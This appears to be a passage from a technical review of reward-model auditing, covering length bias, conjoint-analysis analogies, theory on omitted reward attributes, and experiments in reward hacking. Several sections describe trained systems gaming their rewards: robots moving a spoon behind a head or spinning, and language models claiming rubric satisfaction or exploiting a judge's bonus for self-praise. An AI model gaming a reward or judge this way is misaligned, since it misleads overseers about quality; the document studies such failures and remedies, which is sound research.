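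One reply is that good qualities really do occur together. An answer with an invented citation is both untrue and dishonest, and a capable model tends to write answers that are correct, relevant and clear. If so, the reward model's outputs would be correlated even if they measured each quality perfectly, and forcing them to be uncorrelated would make them less accurate.

This is a reasonable objection, and correlations between outputs can't settle it alone. An auditor could compare them with correlations between careful human ratings of the same responses, after correcting for noise in the ratings. Suppose people's ratings of honesty and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.5, and each rating has a reliability of 0.6. The correlation between the qualities themselves is about 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, so a correlation of 0.85 between the outputs would be about right.

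A more direct test uses responses that have one quality but lack another, such as a sincere mistake, which is honest but untrue, or a comforting lie, which may be harmless but is dishonest. The ArmoRM analysis took a similar approach, using pairs from HelpSteer2 that raters had scored far apart on one attribute and close together on the others. The verbosity output identified the more verbose response in 95% of 200 pairs. The helpfulness output identified the more helpful one in only 67%, and several outputs with other names did slightly better at this, although differences that small could be due to chance. ArmoRM's developers trained it partly on the original HelpSteer ratings, so this was a fairly easy test. The results suggest that the label "verbosity" is more trustworthy than the label "helpfulness".

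The analysis also counted an output as invalid if it failed to predict which response people preferred. That is the wrong test for an attribute like verbosity. In Anthropic's data, the verbosity output scored the preferred response higher only 39% of the time. An accurate measure would do the same if people there preferred shorter answers.

### Do reward models like long answers?

Evidence from single-feature changes suggests that whether a judge prefers a longer answer depends on what the added text contains. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won, and so did an answer padded with loosely related detail. Answers with more information beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Asking GPT-4 for a detailed, relevant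 and logical answer raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have rewarded information more than length itself, although these results don't show whether people wanted all of that information.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They used double rewriting to make responses longer, more list-like, more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, four reward models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. Across the pairs, the features' average correlation was +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

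The 39.4% conflict rate overstates how much the models and people disagree. When people are evenly split on a pair, the majority of three votes is close to random, and even a perfect model would conflict with it half the time. Comparing how often the models and people chose the altered version is more informative. The average gap was about 20 percentage points, wide for jargon and vagueness and narrow for sycophancy. Both the models and people strongly favored lists.

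Some rewrites also changed more than the attribute they targeted. In one example, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that mentions "muscular fortification" and cortisol. The long version is also more technical and contains new information, so people who rejected it may have been reacting to the jargon. The second rewrite doesn't correct for this if the model adds jargon only when it lengthens text.

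Newer reward models may have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues gave five models a choice between a wrong answer to a school maths question and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). The older DeBERTa model did much better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models did worse when it was verbose, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

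One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, nevertheless tended to give higher scores to longer responses on a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27. A regression audit might have concluded that the model rewards length, but the controlled test showed that padding a correct answer can lower its score. The correlation and the test result are compatible, because longer responses on the benchmark may be better.

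Results from one reward model may not hold for another. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. Rewording the question also changed the pattern of scores, and common words scored higher than they should have. One-word answers are unlike most of what reward models judge, but the differences are large enough that a developer who changes reward models should repeat the audit.

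### Removing a preference for length

Most methods for removing length bias estimate how reward depends on length and then subtract that part. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, a simple example, subtracts the average reward of responses of similar length from each response's score, so that long and short responses have the same average. This raised scores on a benchmark by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also works on models that are already trained, and corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as well as length.

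Such corrections can also penalise answers that need to be long. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier methods made reward models less accurate for this reason.

A correction can also seem to work better than it does. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, subtracting a linear length effect makes the measured effect zero by construction on the data used to estimate it, but length may still matter on other responses. A flat relationship between length and reward isn't always a good sign either. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a model whose average reward hardly changes with length on preferred answers to maths questions. Those answers are presumably of similar quality, so a flat line is desirable. On a mixture of good and bad answers, it could mean that the model ignores real differences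 in quality.

Training on edited pairs avoids some of these problems because the content stays roughly the same while the style changes. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee create pairs that separate the quality of the content from its verbosity. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature always loses. This cut the average gap between models and people from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points and reduced conflicts with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. But always marking the exaggerated version as worse contradicts the people in the same study who liked lists. It would be better to label each edited pair by how people vote on it.

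Another option is to keep the features and make them visible. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt alongside the text. The models then predicted human choices better. Each feature had only a weak effect by itself, and the combinations mattered more. Better predictions don't prove that the weights are right, as the earlier sections showed, but a developer can at least inspect the weight on length and change it.

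### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model favors long answers. Unknown to the developer, the model gives two points for a correct answer and subtracts half a point for a long one. The developer audits it on 100 long answers, 80 of them correct, and 100 short answers, 30 of them correct.

The long answers score 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 on average, and the short ones score 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so length appears to add half a point. The developer then tries several other methods.

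| Method | Apparent effect of length |
|---|---|
| Compare the average scores of long and short answers | +0.50 |
| Regression that includes correctness, with 20% of the labels wrong | +0.21 |
| The same regression with 10% of the labels wrong | −0.07 |
| The same regression with perfect labels | −0.50 |
| A language model expands the short answers | +0.20 |
| The language model then shortens the expanded answers again | −0.50 |
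| A program adds an irrelevant paragraph to the same answers | −0.50 |

Labelling errors make the regression attribute some of the effect of correctness to length, as in the earlier example with noisy accuracy scores. When a tenth of the labels are wrong, the estimated effect of length is close to zero, and when a fifth are wrong, it has the wrong sign.

Expanding the short answers gives a misleading result for another reason. The language model also corrects 35 of the 70 wrong ones, which adds 0.7 points to the average, more than the extra length takes away. The corrections remain when the model shortens the answers again, so comparing the two rewritten versions isolates the effect of length. If the shortening had made ten correct answers wrong by removing an essential step, the estimate would have been −0.3.

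The +0.50 is still useful because it correctly predicts that the reward model will tend to pick long answers if the developer uses it to choose among answers like these. The −0.50 predicts how the score changes when a system pads an answer without improving it.

Neither number shows how large the penalty for padding should be. To find out, the developer shows people the same answers with and without the irrelevant paragraph, and 45% prefer the padded version. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of −0.5 predicts 38%, so the model already penalises padding somewhat more than people do. A developer who had looked only at the first row of the table would have subtracted another half point from every long answer, which would have raised the penalty for padding to a full point and lowered the predicted share to 27%.

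## Optimising a reward outside the data it was fitted on

An error that barely affects a reward model's predictions can have a large effect on a system trained to raise its score. Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 for each unit of accuracy and 0.2 for each unit of confident tone, although people care only about accuracy. If the two features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance among ordinary responses, the model gives the higher score to the more accurate of two responses 94% of the time.

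Suppose a developer trains a system on the reward. If improving accuracy by one unit takes ten times as much training as improving tone by one unit, training raises the reward twice as fast through tone as through accuracy, so the system mostly learns to sound confident. The 94% no longer applies, because the new responses differ from the old ones mainly in tone. If the confident responses in the original data were also the accurate ones, that would no longer hold after training.

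### Effects depend on the profiles shown

Conjoint researchers have a milder version of this problem when they apply estimates from one set of profiles to another. Political scientists usually report how much an attribute changes the chance that people choose a profile, averaged over all the other attributes. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, point out that this average depends on how often the survey shows each combination. In 88% of the political science articles they reviewed, every level of an attribute was equally likely to appear.

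In one study, 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of hypothetical candidates. Being a woman made almost no difference to support for candidates for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). Two thirds of the hypothetical Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 Republican legislators in the real data. A reanalysis using profiles that resembled real members of Congress found that being a woman lowered support for a Republican by 1.98 points and raised it for a Democrat by 5.69.

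De la Cuesta and colleagues got these last two figures by fitting a model with all two-way interactions to the original answers, then using it to simulate a survey of realistic candidates. Reweighting the original answers directly gave similar estimates with much wider margins of error. When they reweighted for congressional and presidential candidates together, the margins of error for both parties included zero.

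The effect of gender shifted because it depended on the candidate's other attributes. For presidential candidates it hardly depended on them, and the realistic profiles gave about the same result as the original ones. A weighted sum has no interactions, so a developer who uses one assumes that a feature is worth the same in every combination and at every level. But people may welcome another paragraph in a 50-word answer and resent it in a 1,000-word one. If most answers in the data are short, the fitted weight on length will be positive, and a system trained on that reward will keep adding paragraphs.

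Conjoint analysts guard against this by staying within the levels they tested, and the documentation for Sawtooth Software's *CBC market simulator* warns users who go beyond them. But a search within those levels can also go wrong. Selove and Hauser (2010) describe simulators in which competitors don't respond to a new product. The best design in such a simulator may be a copy of a rival's product at a slightly lower price, but in a real market the rival would probably cut its price too. Every part-worth could be correct, and the search would still pick a design whose profits depend on how the rival responds, which the simulator leaves out.

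### When the reward leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, showed when an omission of this kind must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person always wants more of each of several attributes of the world. The system's reward also rises with each attribute it includes, but omits at least one. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once these run out, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

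Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with low values for the rewarded attributes and high values for the others, then raises the rewarded ones equally.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True utility |
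|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers benefit, because the rewarded attributes start low and are easy to raise. Later, raising the reward becomes worse for them, and the last 0.1 of reward lowers their utility by 1.9.

The general proof starts with a system that has reached the highest possible reward. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the reward, so the reward can't have been at its highest. Omitted attributes therefore end at their minimum, though this does little harm if the minimum is tolerable.

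A system that keeps raising its reward will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, the set of possible states at least as good as that level must be bounded, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. One state in the set then has the highest reward. Second, an attribute omitted from the reward must still have room to fall in that state, so that the system can lower it and raise a rewarded one. The new state has a higher reward than anything in the set, so it must lie outside the set and be worse than the given level.

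The proof depends on both conditions. The harm comes from diminishing returns or rising costs. If two attributes trade one for one in resources and are equally valuable at every level, raising one at the expense of the other never changes utility, even though the set is unbounded. The omitted attribute must also be able to fall a long way. It can't in the recommender example, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present that example as meeting their conditions. Negative values would use up resources too, because their squares count towards the limit. The system therefore stops lowering the attribute at zero, and utility ends below its starting point without collapsing.

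Real training also stops long before the highest possible reward, and some qualities of a text barely conflict. A text can be made more polite, for instance, with little loss of accuracy. The theorem is more useful for predicting which attributes will decline, namely those that the reward leaves out, that conflict with rewarded ones, and that can get much worse. Correct weights on the listed attributes don't prevent this, because the theorem holds even when those weights are correct.

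A reward can also wrongly include something that people value only as a means to something else. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward for reaching its goal but must then spend a long time elsewhere. If an intermediate step also carries a small reward, the agent can get more reward on average by staying at that step and never reaching the goal. Rewarding length has the same flaw if people value length only because longer answers tend to contain more facts.

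### Three robots trained on accurate reward models

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, were the first to study this problem systematically in rewards learned from comparisons. They used simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. For each task, they took a well-trained controller, replaced varying shares of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, and recorded 324 runs. A program compared every pair of runs by true reward, and the researchers trained a small neural network on the resulting 52,326 comparisons to estimate the reward. They then trained new controllers on this learned reward.

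| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failing controllers scored higher on the learned rewards than the successful ones. In the feeding task, they averaged 277, compared with 124 for the successful controllers. Poor training of the controllers therefore doesn't explain the failures.

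In most of the recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it. On the recorded runs, this worked almost as well as the ordinary distance. But a spoon behind the person's head scored higher than a spoon in the mouth, so the new controller moved the spoon behind the head.

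The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recorded runs, faster movement came with slightly higher true reward, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. Spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the data, so speed added a lot to the predicted reward despite its small weight, much as with the confident tone.

Tien and colleagues then tested what makes such errors worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, improved the reaching robot's performance almost in proportion to the number removed. This didn't help the feeding robot, whose main problem was a relevant input that the network used wrongly. Mistakes in the comparisons made the controllers much worse but hardly affected test accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse controllers than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

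Performance fell most when a cause was hidden from the reward model. When the model couldn't observe what happened to the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4% in that set of runs. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A controller that lacked the same information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the hidden information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

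The researchers chose these tasks because they showed the problem, so the results don't indicate how common it is. In another task, where a simulated animal had to run and the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was about right given enough comparisons.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how wrong a reward learned from demonstrations, rather than comparisons, can be when the assumed link between rewards and human behaviour is slightly wrong. In the worst case, a tiny error in the link can produce a very large error in the reward, but only if the error falls exactly on the actions in the data. If the likelihood curves enough as each weight changes, the expected squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the error in the link. For a logit, this bound is weakest when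 two features almost always occur together, the case that matters most here, because the likelihood is then nearly flat. Hong and colleagues also note that nearly correct weights guarantee nothing about performance unless one knows where the system will act, since some environments amplify small differences between rewards.

### Language models on unfamiliar prompts

With language models, the simplest way to move outside the fitted data is to change the prompts. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tested reward models on prompts from a different dataset. The researchers used each reward model to train a small language model and to pick the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the results with a larger reward model fitted to preferences from the new dataset.

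Using a reward model with a separate output for length to pick responses led to slightly better ones, but training the system on it led to worse ones, so length was evidently not the only problem. The researchers then averaged an ordinary comparison-based reward with scores from a second model trained on ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. This average did better than the length-based method in both uses, but it was worse at picking responses than the comparison-based reward alone, because the second model had few ratings to learn from and scored the attributes inaccurately.

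Training one network on both comparisons and attribute ratings gave the best results. Its comparison score worked about as well alone as when averaged with its attribute scores, so the ratings seem to have helped mainly by changing what the network learned to recognise. These models were small, and quality was measured with another reward model, which may make some of the same mistakes.

### Training against rubrics

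A rubric can fail because the judge applies it wrongly or because it leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

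With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Part of this rise could occur without new exploitation, because once the model has met the criteria it can meet, a larger share of the newly marked ones will be judging errors. But the medical model also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, the benchmark with physicians' criteria, after step 200. With the strong judge, the panel rejected 15 to 28% of the newly marked criteria, with no upward trend.

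Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, left a required claim unstated, or merely touched on the right topic.

Using a strong judge didn't solve the second problem. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it compared medical responses using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared responses without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

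In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, and 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument if we treat the reader's attention as the shared resource. However, the evidence is only correlational, and no people compared the responses. The strong-judge model's continued improvement on HealthBench doesn't settle the matter, because 76% of the weight there also rewards responses for containing something.

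During training in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the model's responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric's scores no longer separated good responses from bad ones there.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to see which ones a model would learn to exploit. The judge gave a bonus for one feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The model trained on medical prompts with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

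The timing of exploitation depended on how the feature related to real success early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses and below 1 if it is less common. In the two runs with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, exploitation began after more than 450 steps. In the three runs with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, it began after 68 to 116 steps. There were only six runs, and the features also differed in other ways. Still, the pattern is discouraging, because misattribution gives weight to features that accompany quality, and models seem to start exploiting these soonest.

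### What developers can do during training

If a reward model's training data includes no examples of a spoon behind someone's head, the obvious remedy is to show people the new behaviour and ask for their preferences again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the reward can keep utility rising if the system wastes no resources and changes slowly compared with the updates. Each update must reward the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, so someone has to notice which attributes the previous reward left out.

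The experimental evidence is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons helped stop their agents from exploiting the reward. Tien and colleagues tried 50 rounds of updates, each time comparing ten new runs with one another and with the old ones. The reward model's test accuracy stayed high, but the robots still did badly. The researchers call this a preliminary test, and more new runs per round might have helped.

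Another remedy is to penalise behaviour that differs from the data. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracted its estimate of unfamiliarity from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, and none helped. The robots appear to have exploited the second network as well, and performance got even worse. Developers of language models usually penalise changes from the original model instead, which doesn't require a detector. But this penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, and a small change in probabilities can still make behaviour worse.

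Where the data can't determine the weights, a developer can keep several sets of weights and choose actions that do reasonably well under all of them. Analysts A and B fitted the same city's sales equally well, though A gave speed a weight of 1.0 and restaurant rating 0.2, and B gave the reverse. Spending the whole budget on speed gains 1.0 according to A but only 0.2 according to B. A cautious company would split the budget, because if half of it buys half of each improvement, the split gains 0.6 according to both.

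*RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models, which apply this idea, among the common remedies. Ensembles take more compute to run, and they can't help with an attribute that every model in the ensemble omits. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a related method that takes less compute. At each training step they ignored a random 30 to 50% of a rubric's criteria, so that no trick for satisfying one criterion would work every time. They trained on one set of rubrics, then had a stronger judge grade the model on other benchmarks. The table gives the results for their largest model, which has eight billion parameters.

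| Score from the stronger judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best score during ordinary training | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Average late in ordinary training | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Average late in training, ignoring about half the criteria | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given higher scores in both subjects. Yang and colleagues also had some success dropping similar criteria together, because if only one is dropped, a near-duplicate can keep rewarding the same trick.

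Developers need a signal other than the training score to decide when to stop training, because that score was still rising when quality fell. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much per token, but they needed it only every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less probable those responses are when the model doesn't have the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But this signal also depends on the rubric, so developers can't use it to detect a missing criterion.

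Adding the missing attribute deals with the cause more directly. The scratching robot performed much better once the reward model had an input indicating whether a proper scratch had occurred. For rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria that penalise faults, although they didn't test this. Better measurement can also help. *OPD Before RL* regrades responses with a judge that must quote the text supporting each criterion, so that a response can't earn credit just by claiming success. *RubricArmor* looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.

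Adding attributes is compatible with Tien and colleagues' finding that removing irrelevant inputs helps. In their reaching task, the reward model had exact measurements of everything that mattered, so removing the other inputs discarded nothing useful. With text, accuracy scores are noisy, and dropping length would mostly shift its weight to related features. A developer should remove a feature only when the remaining ones accurately measure what people care about.

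### Whether learned features avoid the problem

A network that takes the whole response as input can in principle respond to attributes that a rubric's author left out. But it still learns from the same comparisons, and if accuracy and detail are correlated in them, it can fit the comparisons in even more ways than a weighted sum can.

Tien and colleagues' reward models were small networks of this kind. The network for the scratching task had all the information it needed to detect a scratch, but more data and a larger network didn't enable it to do so. In another comparison, the larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the recorded behaviour (a distance of 0.21 compared with 0.23) but further from it on the behaviour that training produced (0.71 compared with 0.60). Modern language models start with far richer features, and the joint training on ratings and comparisons suggests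 that such features can be improved. Richer features reduce the risk of omitting an attribute, but developers still need data in which the attributes vary separately.

Named features also let designers stop the reward from rising once a feature passes its highest level in the data, a safeguard that is hard to build into a network. With this cap, the spinning robot would have gained nothing from extra speed. The cap would not guard against new combinations of familiar levels, such as a short, confident answer that is wrong.
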